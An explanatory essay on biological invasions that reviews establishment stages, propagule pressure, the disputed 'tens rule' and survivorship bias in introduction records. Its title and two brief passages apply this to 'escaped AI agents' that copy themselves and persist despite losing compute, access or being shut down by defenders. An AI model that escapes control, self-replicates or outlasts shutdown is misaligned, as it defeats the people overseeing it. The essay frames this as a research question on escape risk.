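# Establishment failure, the tens rule and propagule pressure in biological invasions, and what they imply for escaped AI agents

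## What counts as establishment, and what is propagule pressure?

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species out of its native region and it gets loose somewhere else, by design or by accident. Some of these species take over. Kudzu smothers trees in the southeastern United States, and feral pigs tear up vegetation in northern Australia. Many others die within weeks, live for years without breeding, or breed for a while and then dwindle away. Invasion biologists have long looked for what makes some populations last, but few factors have explained much consistently. In *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* (2005), Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn proposed a simple factor, the number of individuals people release. A propagule is any seed, spore or animal that could help to found a population.

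People who study AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, now ask the same question. An agent that sets up one working copy of itself has not yet founded a lasting population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that additions must outpace losses, and agents are lost when they run out of computing budget, lose their access or defenders shut them down.

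### One parrot, four stages

Botanists long described invasions by the barriers that a plant must cross, and zoologists by the stages that a species passes through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two into a scheme of four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), each with its own barriers. A species can fail at any stage. The glossary entry *invasion stages* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, gives the same stages and barriers.

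The budgerigar, a small parrot from the dry interior of Australia, has at one place or another reached nearly every point on this path.

Transport means crossing a geographical barrier with human help. A species fails at this stage if nobody moves it or if it dies on the way. The curry wattle, an Australian shrub, has never been moved out of its native range, as far as anyone knows. By contrast, breeders have kept budgerigars in cages since the 1840s, and Florida Breeding Bird Atlas II's *Budgerigar* (2024) reports that about 240,000 were imported into the United States between 1925 and 1940.

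A species brought to a new region counts as introduced only once it gets out into the environment there. A budgerigar that lives and dies in a London sitting room has been transported to Britain but not introduced in the ecological sense. Officials sometimes prevent introduction. Australian researchers imported the insect *Temnocerus debilis* to attack an invasive shrub and tested it in quarantine, but the authorities rejected the application to release it. Other species are never held in captivity, such as the marine animals that ships carry in ballast water and pump straight into a foreign harbour. In Florida, people reportedly released up to 3,000 budgerigars at a time from the 1950s on, according to a 2001 history of the birds by the ornithologist Pranty. In a later article, *Extirpation of the Budgerigar (Melopsittacus undulatus) from Florida*, Pranty (2015) warned that the claims of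 large releases came from second- or third-hand sources, so there is no reliable count of the population's founders.

To establish, a population must pass two barriers, survival and reproduction. Blackburn and colleagues grade the outcomes. In the lowest grade, the animals cannot survive for any significant time, as happens to cage birds that escape in Britain. In the second, they survive but do not breed. In the third, they breed, but the population cannot sustain itself. Budgerigars on Tresco, an island off south-west England, were in this grade from 1972 to 1975, raising young apparently only because people gave them food and shelter. In the top grade, the population is self-sustaining, which is what most authors mean by establishment. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for a population that is self-sustaining "but not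 necessarily spreading".

A population can breed without sustaining itself, and the difference is easy to miss in the field. If 100 birds raise 30 young a year and lose 40 birds, an observer will still find chicks every spring, even though the population is shrinking by a tenth each year. At that rate, about 12 birds remain after twenty years. This is why definitions of establishment usually require persistence over several generations, though someone still has to choose how many. A steady supply of newcomers can also make a population look healthy until the supply stops. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, separates the individuals that people keep adding from the offspring that a species produces by itself. Florida still has free-flying budgerigars, but the atlas describes them as escaped or released pets that do not persist.

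The birds did much better on Florida's Gulf coast. They were breeding there by about 1960, and by the late 1970s perhaps 20,000 or more lived along 160 km of shoreline. In a one-year study in 1978, twelve ringed females laid an average of 3.7 clutches each.

In the last stage, spread, individuals travel and found new populations where they land. *The spread of non-native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from dispersal, in which individuals travel, and adds that the field has no widely accepted threshold for how much of this counts as spread. In Florida, Pranty thinks that the birds reached Hernando and Hillsborough counties by themselves, but that the flocks in Manatee and Sarasota counties more likely came from separate local releases or escapes. If so, part of those 160 km came from separate introductions whose ranges joined up.

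An established species can fail at this stage by staying where it started, or it can spread and then collapse, as the budgerigar did in Florida. Volunteers on the annual Christmas bird counts found 6,895 there in the winter of 1977–78 and 385 ten winters later. Competition with house sparrows for nest sites is the suspected cause, though Blackburn and colleagues called the reasons unknown. One of the last flocks nested in about 40 boxes in a back yard. Most of those birds were gone soon after the house changed owners in 2012 and the boxes were removed, and the last budgerigars on the Gulf coast disappeared in April 2014. That final flock may not have counted as self-sustaining, but the population as a whole bred for half a century before it died out, long enough to satisfy almost any definition of establishment.

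A species that fails to establish in a place may succeed there after a later release, as starlings did in New York, so a failed introduction does not show that the place is unsuitable.

The word "invasive" needs more care than these other terms because researchers define it differently. Blackburn and colleagues call a species fully invasive if it disperses, survives and reproduces at many sites, whether or not it does any harm. Pearson uses the word mainly for pests. A figure for the share of species that "become invasive" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

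### A success rate needs a unit

Suppose people release one species of finch ten times and it establishes once. The success rate by species is 100%, because the only species in the sample now has a lasting population. The success rate by release is 10%. If the ten releases took place in four countries, the rate by species and region is one success in four pairs, or 25%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A government can use the rate by species to judge whether the finch can live wild somewhere, but it needs the rate by release to judge what will probably happen the next time a cage breaks open.

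The rate by species also rises with the number of releases. If each release has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, a species released once has a 10% chance of establishing somewhere, while the same species released ten times has a 65% chance (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power). Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the same problem can affect every release. *Sibinia fastigiata*, another insect that Australia imported to control the same shrub, failed at every release, perhaps because the shrub flowers at a different time there than in its native range, and many more releases might not have helped.

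Real data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological control of weeds*, analysed a world catalogue of insects, mites, fungi and other natural enemies that people released to attack weeds. They report establishment by species and by release. Adding up their figures for eleven world regions also gives a rate for species-by-region pairs.

| Unit of counting | Cases | Established | Rate |
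|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 468 | 332 | 70.9% |
| Species-by-region pairs | 760 | 523 | 68.8% |
| Releases | 1,555 | 982 | 63.2% |

The gap is modest here, either because many species were released only once or twice or because the failures cluster in certain species. It is wider among moths and butterflies, where 65.6% of species and 51.8% of releases established.

The establishment rate also depends on what counts as a release. The catalogue treats two releases of one species as separate only if they took place in different countries, drew on different source populations, targeted different weeds, or happened more than five years apart. If a team opens ten boxes of beetles on ten farms over two summers, that can therefore count as a single release, and counting each box separately would give a different rate.

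The budgerigar's success rate in Florida depends on what is counted and when. By species, it is one success out of one. By county, Pranty's list shows free-flying birds in 32 counties and lasting populations in six of them, or 19%. Without the two counties that the birds probably reached unaided, the rate is four in 30, or 13%. The rate per release can't be calculated because nobody recorded the releases. All these figures are for the years before 2014, and none of the populations survives today.

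Two rates can also agree by accident. *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* gives an average establishment rate of 63% for 123 species that people had introduced into six countries. This is close to the 63.2% for weed control releases, but the first figure is an average over countries, the second is a share of releases, and the organisms are quite different. Interpreting the tens rule, the claim that about one introduced species in ten establishes and about one established species in ten becomes a pest, likewise requires first knowing what its author was counting.

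### Counting what people put in

Researchers have used the terms for the number released as inconsistently as the terms for success. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2009), in *The more you introduce the more you get*, found at least three definitions of propagule pressure in use. They renamed one of them colonization pressure, which is the number of species that people introduce to one place. Cassey and colleagues distinguish three other terms. Propagule size is the number of individuals in one release, and propagule number is the number of separate releases. Propagule pressure combines the two into the total number of individuals of a species that people introduce.

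Three invented islands make the differences plain. Each receives 60 parrots.

| | Island A | Island B | Island C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 60 budgerigars on one day | 10 budgerigars a year for six years | 15 birds from each of four species, on one day |
| Propagule size | 60 | 10 | 15 for each species |
| Propagule number | 1 | 6 | 1 for each species |
| Propagule pressure | 60 | 60 | 15 for each species |
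| Colonization pressure | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Comparisons between places should account for colonization pressure. If island C ends up with two wild parrot species and island A with one, the difference could simply reflect that people brought four species to C and only one to A. C need not have a milder climate or fewer predators. Lockwood and colleagues argue that researchers should start by assuming that more species establish where people introduce more, and only then consider other explanations.

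Islands A and B are harder to choose between, since both have the same propagule pressure. The answer depends on what kills small populations.

One danger is demographic stochasticity, which is chance variation in individual births and deaths. Of ten birds, eight may happen to be male, or a cat may take the only two good layers in the same week. Among a thousand birds, such accidents largely cancel out. Environmental stochasticity is chance variation in conditions that affect the whole population, such as a drought or a hard winter. Larger numbers give much less protection here, because the same frost reaches every bird. *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* (Simberloff 2009) argues that large releases mainly reduce demographic risk, while repeated releases mainly reduce environmental risk, because a flock that arrives next year misses this year's frost. By that reasoning,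 island A's birds are better protected against chance births and deaths, and island B's against bad weather.

Small populations can also suffer for reasons other than chance. Some animals do worse on average when there are few of them, most obviously because they have trouble finding mates. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after one of the two researchers who reported in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. A weak Allee effect slows a small population's growth. Under a strong one, a population grows only if it is above a threshold size. Below that size, deaths outnumber births and the population shrinks, even without bad luck.

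A threshold would make establishment less likely on island B. If budgerigars there needed about 30 birds to sustain a population, each flock of ten would start to dwindle on arrival, and establishment would depend on whether enough survivors were left when the next flock came. The 60 birds on island A would start well above the threshold, so the main danger to them would be a single bad winter.

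## Do only one in ten introduced species establish?

About half of the introduced vertebrate species on record have established, not one in ten, and in several groups the share is higher. Rates for plants and insects appear to be lower, but the evidence on them is thinner. Despite these findings, popular books still repeat the tens rule and managers still plan with it. In a survey of more than 350 experts about 33 hypotheses of invasion biology, it was the seventh best known, as Jeschke and Pyšek report in *Tens rule* (2018). *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* lists it and propagule pressure as the only two hypotheses that directly address what makes an introduction succeed. The pairing is odd because the tens rule, unlike propagule pressure, gives only a rate of success and not a possible cause.

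### Where the figure came from

The British ecologist Mark Williamson developed the rule from an analysis of British invasions that he published with K. C. Brown in 1986. He gave it its familiar form in 1996, in his own book and in an article with Alastair Fitter. Jeschke and Pyšek describe the full rule as three steps. About 10% of the species that people transport beyond their native range get into the wild, where ecologists call them introduced or casual species. About 10% of these establish, meaning that they form viable populations. About 10% of the established species then become invasive or become pests. Out of 1,000 species that people bring into a country, 100 would get into the wild, ten would establish and one would become invasive or a pest.

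Williamson counted anything from 5% to 20% as agreement with the tens rule, a range he reached partly by considering confidence intervals. Some tolerance is reasonable because small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If two species out of 20 establish, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. But the tolerance compounds over successive steps. Over the last two steps together, anything from 0.25% to 4% of introduced species could become pests without contradicting the rule, a sixteenfold range.

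The rule's starting point causes more confusion than its range. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, a study of the damage biological control agents do to non-target plants, describes the rule as a tenth of the organisms imported into Britain establishing there. In the three-step version, a tenth of imported species get loose, which is what "introduced" means, and only 1% of imported species establish. Confusing "imported" with "introduced" therefore changes the expected establishment rate by a factor of ten.

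The end point, "pest", is no clearer. Williamson did not define the word, and he acknowledged that people disagree about it. Many later authors replaced it with "invasive", which is just as ambiguous.

The evidence behind the rule came mostly from plants. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, trace the figure for the last step to small groups of plant species in Great Britain and Australia. Jeschke and Pyšek criticize the number itself more harshly, writing that it rests on no model or other defensible argument and was simply picked to express the idea that most introduced species fail. These two accounts are compatible, because the figure may describe certain British plants well enough even if there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

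The people who proposed the tens rule made an exception for the insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. By their count, 61% of these established and 32% went on to control the weed, partly because people released them deliberately and in large numbers. The catalogue that Schwarzländer and colleagues analysed gives nearly the same establishment rate. If large releases help to raise the rate from one in ten to six in ten, then the 10% depends partly on how many individuals people usually release, and it would change if they released more or fewer.

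People have nevertheless applied the figure well beyond British plants. In 1993 Williamson and Regal extended it to genetically modified organisms. But without a mechanism behind the figure, we can't tell which new cases it covers, so it doesn't justify concluding that nine out of ten escaped AI agents would die out. The figure is also a proportion of species, not of escapes, and it is far from obvious what would count as a species of AI agent.

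### Vertebrates

Jonathan Jeschke, an ecologist in Berlin, has tested the rule repeatedly. In 2005 he and David Strayer examined the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to Europe or North America. They counted how many of these species people had introduced to the other continent, how many of those had established and how many had then spread. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread, so about one introduced species in four completed both steps. The Cary Institute, a research centre in New York State, contrasted this result with the 1% probability that dominated risk assessments for invasive species. The tens rule gives 1% for establishment and spread combined, and Jeschke explained the gap by saying that the 1% figure came from plants.

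Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found even higher success rates among mammals introduced around the world. Averaged across islands and continents, 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established. Of the established species, 63% of the mammals and 34% of the birds had become invasive. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly half of the introduced mammals and a sixth of the introduced birds became invasive, compared with the one in a hundred that the tens rule predicts.

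Jeschke had no worldwide data on propagule pressure, so he did not conclude that mammals are tougher or more adaptable than birds. People may have released mammals in larger groups or more often. He found no significant relationship between success and the size of the island or continent, which counts against the old idea that islands are easier to invade.

Amphibians and reptiles establish at rates between those of birds and mammals. In *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) collected 371 introduction records for 161 amphibian species and 1,201 records for 469 reptile species. They report average success rates of 67% for amphibians and 62% for reptiles, but only 206 of the amphibian records (56%) and 560 of the reptile records (47%) are successes.

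A gap like this arises when researchers calculate a rate for each species or place first and then average the rates. Suppose one frog species was introduced once and established, while another was introduced ten times and established twice. The average of the two species' rates is 60%, because both species count equally, but only three of the 11 introductions succeeded, or 27%. For reptiles, the choice of method shifts the figure by 15 percentage points, which is more than the 10% rate that Ferreira and colleagues set out to test. With either method, the rate is several times what the tens rule predicts. It was lower in Europe and North America, where Ferreira and colleagues presumed the data to be good, but still above 10%.

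*Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions* (Ruesink 2005) counts 1,424 cases in FishBase, a database of the world's fishes, in which people first brought a freshwater species from one country to another. The fish established in 64% of them. The rate was 76% (384 of 506 cases) where people wanted the fish to live wild, and 57% (524 of 918) where they farmed or used the fish without any stated wish for it to settle. Some farmed fish may never have escaped their ponds, in which case they were transported but not introduced. Excluding any such cases would raise the rate further above 10%.

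Ruesink also built a statistical model to separate risky introductions from safe ones. Fish were more likely to establish if they came from small-bodied families, were omnivores, or were brought to countries with many species found nowhere else. Ruesink then applied the model to 445 introductions not used to build it. Among these, 40% of the introductions rated low risk established, compared with 90% of those rated high risk. Even the low-risk introductions therefore established four times as often as the tens rule predicts.

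A single average can hide large differences within a group. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* reports on 95 bird species introduced to Taiwan. The best predictor of whether a species established there was how many countries it had already invaded. Of the 39 species that had invaded at least two, 59.0% established in Taiwan, compared with 23.2% of the other 56. Across both groups, about 38% established, well below Jeschke's 50% for birds. The species that had invaded more countries may be better at settling in new places, but they may also be popular cage birds that people release more often. The comparison alone can't separate the two explanations.

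### Marine species, plants and insects

Reported rates for marine species are about as high as those for mammals. Coppis and Gittenberger (2024), in *Seventies Rule for the Establishment of Non-Native Marine Species*, compared 27 published lists of non-native species. In the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean, an average of 76% of the species first detected between 1991 and 2020 had established. The lists for the Baltic Sea, New Zealand, South Africa and Brazil gave rates between 67% and 77%, and the one for the Black Sea gave 100%. Coppis and Gittenberger propose replacing the tens rule with a "Seventies Rule" in the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

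As they acknowledge, their figure is the share of detected species that established, not the share of all introduced species. A barnacle that dies within a month of falling off a ship's hull is rarely recorded. They also accepted some fairly weak evidence of establishment. For the Dutch and Irish lists, sightings in the same place in different years were enough, although a ship could bring the same species back every summer.

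They excluded all 275 species of fish because so many had come through the Suez Canal, a route with no equivalent near the other seas. Of those species, 190 appeared as failures on at least one list and 130 appeared as successes on at least one, so leaving them out probably raised the average. None of this brings the figure near 10%, but 76% is best read as the chance that a marine species will last once someone has noticed it, not the chance that it will last when a ship has just released it into a harbour.

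Insects are one of the few groups for which anyone still gives an establishment rate of about 10%. A 2002 report by the US National Academies notes that thousands of non-native plant-eating insects reach the United States every year but rarely establish. It estimates that 10% of insect species introduced to a new range establish, compared with about 33% of those carefully chosen for biological control. The report cites Williamson and Fitter alongside this estimate, so the estimate may not be independent of the tens rule.

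Jeschke and Pyšek put the average success rate for plants and invertebrates at about 25%. This figure covers all the steps of an invasion, from escape to spread, so it is not strictly an establishment rate. It suggests that plants and invertebrates fail more often than vertebrates, but less often than nine times in ten.

| Group | What the researchers counted | Share established | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
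| Mammals | Introduced species, averaged across islands and continents | 79% | Jeschke |
| Birds | Introduced species, averaged across islands and continents | 50% | Jeschke |
| Birds in Taiwan | 95 introduced species | 38% | *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* |
| Amphibians | 371 introduction records | 67% on average, 56% of records | Ferreira and colleagues |
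| Reptiles | 1,201 introduction records | 62% on average, 47% of records | Ferreira and colleagues |
| Freshwater fish | 1,424 first introductions from one country to another | 64% | Ruesink |
| Marine species other than fish | Newly detected species in the north-east Atlantic and Mediterranean | 76% | Coppis and Gittenberger |
| Insects | Introduced species (an estimate) | 10% | National Academies |

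The rows can't be ranked directly against each other because they don't all count the same thing. The bird and mammal figures, for instance, count species, whereas the fish figure counts arrivals in a country, so one species can appear in it many times.

### From established to invasive

The rule's last step, from established species to pest, needs its own evidence because a high rate of establishment does not imply a high rate of harm. A plant can be common in a country for a century without causing problems.

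The largest test of the step from established to invasive is by Pfadenhauer and Bradley, who compiled a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. They calculated what share of the established plants in each place were invasive, meaning that they had negative impacts there. They did not measure how many introduced plants establish. The share averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents, and ranged from 7.2% to 33.8% in places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native plants. It was higher on islands than on mainlands. It was also higher in the tropics, which surprised them because many ecologists think species-rich tropical ecosystems are hard to invade.

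Rates can rise with area even when the plants behave no differently, because a plant needs to do harm in only one place to count. If two neighbouring countries have the same 20 established plants, and three do harm in one country and a different three in the other, the rate is 15% in each country but 30% (six out of 20) in the two combined.

The Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center (NE CASC), the US research centre whose team carried out the study, recommends a "twenties rule" as a better rule of thumb worldwide. But it found an average of only 11.1% in the north-eastern states and Canadian provinces. According to NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), managers there can keep assuming about 10%, while those on islands or in the tropics should assume 20% or more.

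Britain, where the rule began, also fits it fairly closely. The British Trust for Ornithology's *Tackling invasives* reports that Great Britain has more than 2,000 established non-native animal and plant species. About 15% of them have spread and are harming wildlife, human health or the economy. That is above 10% but well within Williamson's range.

### How a definition moves the figure

Much of the disagreement over the rule comes from what people count. Take an invented country where gardeners have imported 1,000 species of plants.

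| What became of them | Species |
|---|---|
| Imported and grown in gardens | 1,000 |
| Found growing outside a garden at least once | 200 |
| Produced seedlings outside gardens | 60 |
| Still there after 25 years without new arrivals | 20 |
| Spread across much of the country | 8 |
| Did serious harm | 3 |

The same plants can give four different establishment rates, depending on what botanists count. If establishment requires a self-sustaining population, 20 of 200 introduced plants establish, or 10%, which matches the tens rule. If seedlings are enough, the count is 60 of 200, or 30%. If the starting point is everything that gardeners imported, as in the looser wording of the rule, the rate is 2%. If botanists overlooked 100 of the plants that came up once and died, the rate is 20 of 100, or 20%.

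The success rate for the step after establishment also depends on how that step is defined. Of the 20 established plants, eight (40%) spread, but only three (15%) did serious harm. Counting spread would therefore weigh against the tens rule, while counting harm would support it. Jeschke and Pyšek split the rule in two for this reason. Their "invasion tens rule" covers the steps from transport to spread, and their "impact tens rule" covers harm. They argue that harm is not a stage of invasion, because a species can do damage at any point. A newly arrived parasite or pathogen, for example, may kill its hosts long before it is established.

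Pfadenhauer and Bradley call their results invasion rates, but in these terms they tested the impact rule. In 2018, Jeschke and Pyšek had found too little evidence to propose a better figure for harm. They cited Strayer's estimate that 3% to 30% of established invaders substantially affect how ecosystems function. Pfadenhauer and Bradley later found a fairly similar range for plants, 7.2% to 33.8%.

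The establishment rate, when counted by species, also tends to rise over time. If researchers return to the same region and the same set of species after 30 years, people will usually have introduced many of them again, and each new release gives a species another chance to establish. Jeschke and Pyšek add that this holds only if few of the species that established earlier have since died out, as Florida's budgerigars did.

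Measuring over a larger area also raises the share of introduced species that count as established. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example of a species that people introduce several times to both Liechtenstein and the United States. It is more likely to find a suitable climate, food and partners somewhere in the United States, because conditions there are more varied. The most lenient measure counts a species as established if it has established anywhere in the world. The tens rule specifies neither a period nor an area, so critics and defenders can each choose a scale that supports their view.

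### What is left of the rule

*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012), the first broad review, found 74 tests of the rule in scientific journals. Seven concerned the step from transport to release, 50 the step to establishment and 17 the step to spread or pest status. The review classed results between 5% and 20% as support for the rule, results above 25% as evidence against it, and results below 5% or between 20% and 25% as undecided.

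This scoring favored the rule, because no result could count against it for being too low. A study in which none of 500 species established would have counted as undecided. Even so, only 28% of the tests, about 21 of the 74, supported the rule. Support was significantly higher for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but it did not exceed half of the tests in any group of organisms or any habitat.

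Among habitats, the review found the most support for the rule in marine studies, which is hard to reconcile with Coppis and Gittenberger's later lists, where about three-quarters of introduced marine species established. This may be partly because the review pooled all three steps, while the lists cover only establishment. A vote count also gives a small study as much weight as a large one, so it can show how often researchers found a rate near 10% but not the average rate.

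Jeschke and Pyšek addressed that weakness six years later with a quantitative analysis of 102 tests from 65 publications. They found no support for the rule and recommended abandoning it. They proposed instead that 50% of vertebrate species and 25% of other species pass each step. If 40 new species of vertebrates get loose in a country, the tens rule predicts that four will establish, while the 50% rule predicts 20. Jeschke and Pyšek note that models of whether border controls are worth their cost are sensitive to this probability.

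The new figures fit the data better but share the old rule's main defects. They are flat rates with no mechanism behind them, and they will shift with the period and area a researcher chooses. The 50% figure also covers groups with rates as different as 79% for mammals and 38% for the birds of Taiwan. Jeschke and Pyšek offer the figures as hypotheses to test against future data, and the figures are more useful for that purpose than as forecasts for any particular species.

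The tens rule can still be defended as a rough average for the share of established plants that become harmful. Pfadenhauer and Bradley call it a poor general estimate, but their own average for countries, 17%, falls within the range of 5% to 20% that Williamson allowed, as do the figures for Britain and north-eastern North America. Much of the rule's bad reputation comes from people who applied it to animals or took the 10% literally. But an average is little help in deciding about a particular place, and this one is furthest off where caution matters most. On a tropical island, three in ten established plants may do harm.

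The defence of the tens rule is much weaker for establishment. The 10% figure for insects is an estimate that may derive from the rule itself, and the large counts of vertebrates and marine species all give rates several times higher. A defender can still question the counts, as Simberloff and his co-authors do. They argue that tests of the rule are inadequate while so many failed introductions go unreported.

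## How many failed introductions were never recorded?

Nobody knows, but there may be enough to change the establishment rates a great deal. People can still find an established species decades after it arrives, but one that dies out is recorded only if someone noted its release or found it before it disappeared. Lists of past introductions therefore tend to include nearly all the successes but only some of the failures, which is known as survivorship bias.

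Whether a failed introduction is recorded depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose naturalists survey a wood once every five years, and a few escaped finches live there for six months. The chance that a survey falls within those months is six in sixty, or 10%, while a flock that settles permanently will be there at every survey.

The size of the bias follows from three quantities. Let p be the true establishment rate, s the chance that a success gets onto the record, and f the chance that a failure does. Then:

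observed rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all introductions that succeed and are recorded. The denominator is that share plus the share that fail and are recorded. Suppose 1,000 introductions have a true success rate of 10%, and the record includes every success but only one failure in ten (s = 1, f = 0.1). The record then holds 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so the observed success rate is 100 in 190, or 53%. Anyone who treated that record as complete would reject the tens rule, even though the true rate was exactly 10%.

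The formula can also be used to work out how uneven the recording would have to be. If the true rate for birds were 10%, successes would have to be recorded nine times as often as failures to produce the 50% that Jeschke found. With the same true rate, the ratio would have to be 16 to produce the 64% that Ruesink reports for freshwater fish, and about 34 to produce Jeschke's 79% for mammals. A ratio of 34 is hard to believe for deer, because shipping them overseas takes money and planning and usually leaves paperwork. It is more plausible for mice that leave a ship unnoticed.

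Records of accidental releases are incomplete for other animals too. *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history*, a study of frogs and toads, warns that its data are biased towards successes, especially for accidental releases, and calls this a universal problem in comparing invasive species. The study also had to leave out every introduction whose outcome was unknown. That was sensible, but it probably raises the measured success rate further, since a frog population that nobody has mentioned again is more likely to have died out than to have thrived.

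Successes can go unnoticed as well. New populations are small, and the National Academies' *Establishment* notes that people typically fail to detect them. *Mimosa pigra*, a shrub from Mexico and South America, reached northern Australia around 1900 and stayed in small stands near Darwin until the 1950s, when it began to spread fast. A survey that missed those stands in 1930 would have undercounted successes. Later surveys could correct that mistake, but they couldn't find a population that had already died out.

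The effect of missing failures also depends on whether we count by species or by release. If the record lost all nine failures of the invented finch that established once in ten releases, the rate by release would rise from 10% to 100%, while the rate by species would stay at 100%. Missing failures distort the rate by species only when a species failed everywhere and left no record at all.

### Birds in Hawaii and Britain

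Simberloff and his co-authors examined this problem in birds in 2013. One of them was Williamson, who originated the tens rule, so the paper was partly a defence of his own idea. They compared data on how many non-native birds had established in Hawaii and in Britain with data from an earlier study. They concluded that the rates of establishment, and of established species becoming invasive, had been overestimated because information about failed introductions was missing and because species that became invasive were reported more often than species that did not.

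That second tendency inflates the success rate at the later step even if every failed introduction is on record. Suppose 100 bird species have established in a country and 20 of them are invasive. If a list includes all 20 but only half of the other 80, the invasive share appears to be 20 in 60, or 33%, instead of 20%.

The direction of the bias is hard to dispute, but its size is less certain because the ratio of s to f must differ between places and groups. Birdwatchers have covered Britain closely for generations, so a correction that suits British birds may be far too small for fish in a tropical river. Even if the existing tests of the tens rule are inadequate, the rule may still be wrong. If the 50% figure for birds is unreliable, the true figure could be 40%, 25% or 10%, and only better records of failures can narrow it down.

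Some failed introductions were recorded as successes. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* describes a release of 35 pairs of starlings around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892. An observer saw some starlings in the city in 1901, and according to the account of the release, the birds had "increased remarkably well". Yet a later author gave 1943 as the first record of the species in Oregon, so the Portland birds had evidently died out. An ecologist compiling a list in 1901 could reasonably have listed them as established. Such mistakes inflate the apparent success rate most when real successes are rare. Among 1,000 introductions with 100 successes, mistaking one failure in 20 for a success adds 45 false successes to the 100 real ones.

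### The correction for North American fish

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, tried to estimate how many introductions they had missed, using North American freshwater fish in Europe. Nineteen species had established there. Seventeen of them came from 35 recorded introductions, and the other two had no independent record of their introduction.

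The two unrecorded species show how the bias arises. Ecologists know that someone must have brought them over only because the fish are still there. A species that arrived in the same way but died out would be on no list. If Jeschke and Strayer had added the two species to the recorded cases, they would have had 19 successes in 37 introductions, or 51%, without adding any unrecorded failures.

They scaled up the whole record instead. The introduction records covered 17 of the 19 established species, or 89%, so they assumed that the records covered 89% of all introductions. That gives 19/17 × 35, or about 39 introductions, which means two successes and two failures are missing from the record. The establishment rate is then 19 in 39, or 49%.

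But 17 in 35 is also 49%. The correction cannot change the rate, because it multiplies the successes and the failures by the same number. This assumes that success had no influence on whether an introduction was recorded, which is exactly what the critics doubt. If the assumption holds, the method gives a reasonable estimate of how many introductions are missing, but it provides no evidence for the assumption itself.

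Of the 35 recorded introductions, 18 failed. The table scales up that number under different assumptions about how likely failures were to be recorded, relative to successes.

| Chance that a failure was on record, compared with a success | Estimated failures | Estimated introductions | Establishment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (89%) | 20 | 39 | 49% |
| Half (45%) | 40 | 59 | 32% |
| A fifth (18%) | 101 | 120 | 16% |
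| A tenth (9%) | 201 | 220 | 9% |

For the true establishment rate to be 10%, people must have brought about 190 North American fish species to Europe, nearly five times as many as Jeschke and Strayer estimated, and about 150 of those species must have died out unrecorded. Jeschke and Strayer also report that people had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrate species to the other. If that figure were too low by the same factor, the true share would be close to a quarter. This seems too high for mammals and birds, though perhaps not for small fish that travelled unnoticed with other species. An establishment rate of 30% or 40% would require far fewer unrecorded failures and is much easier to believe.

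### Records made before the outcome is known

The best protection against survivorship bias is a record made before the outcome is known, because success then can't affect whether the case is recorded. Archives of deliberate releases come closest to this. Agencies that release insects against weeds or pests usually note what they released and where, and some of the societies that shipped songbirds to the colonies kept lists. But these releases are rarely typical, because people chose the species, often picked a suitable site and sometimes looked after the animals. An archive can therefore give an accurate establishment rate for planned releases that is a poor guide to escapes.

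Lists of imported species cover accidental introductions better. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* starts from every exotic species known to have been transported to Taiwan's main island, then searches birdwatching databases and websites for escapes and for breeding in the wild. A caged species therefore stays on the list even if nobody ever sees it outdoors. But a species that escaped and died unseen still counts as never introduced, so the establishment rate leaves it out. The study also counted a species as established if a single brood had successfully left the nest, while an earlier study of the same birds required two breeding records. For both reasons, 38% is a generous estimate of the share of introduced species that established in Taiwan.

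Border inspections provide records from an even earlier stage. An inspector who finds a live beetle in a crate records it without knowing whether the species could survive outside. Suppose inspectors open 2% of crates at random and find a certain beetle in four of them each year. About 200 infested crates then arrive each year, and about 196 pass unopened. If the beetle has not established after 20 years, nearly 4,000 infested crates have entered without starting a lasting population, and naturalists may never have seen one of the beetles outdoors.

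But this method counts arrivals, not introductions. Many of those beetles die in the crate or in a heated warehouse and never reach the environment. A rate based on interceptions will therefore be lower than an establishment rate for the same insects, and comparing the two would repeat the confusion of "imported" with "introduced" that has caused persistent problems for the tens rule. Inspectors also tend to open crates that look suspicious, which makes infested crates seem more common than they are. And many arrivals may belong to one species, whereas the National Academies' estimate of 10% is a share of introduced species, so we can't check that estimate against the rarity of establishment among the insects that reach the United States each year.

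Samples of ballast water avoid the first of these problems. A ship pumps the water straight into the harbour, so any live larvae in it have been introduced. Multiplying the larvae per litre by the litres discharged gives an estimate of propagule pressure that includes animals that die the same day. A small sample will still miss rare species, which may be those released in the smallest numbers.

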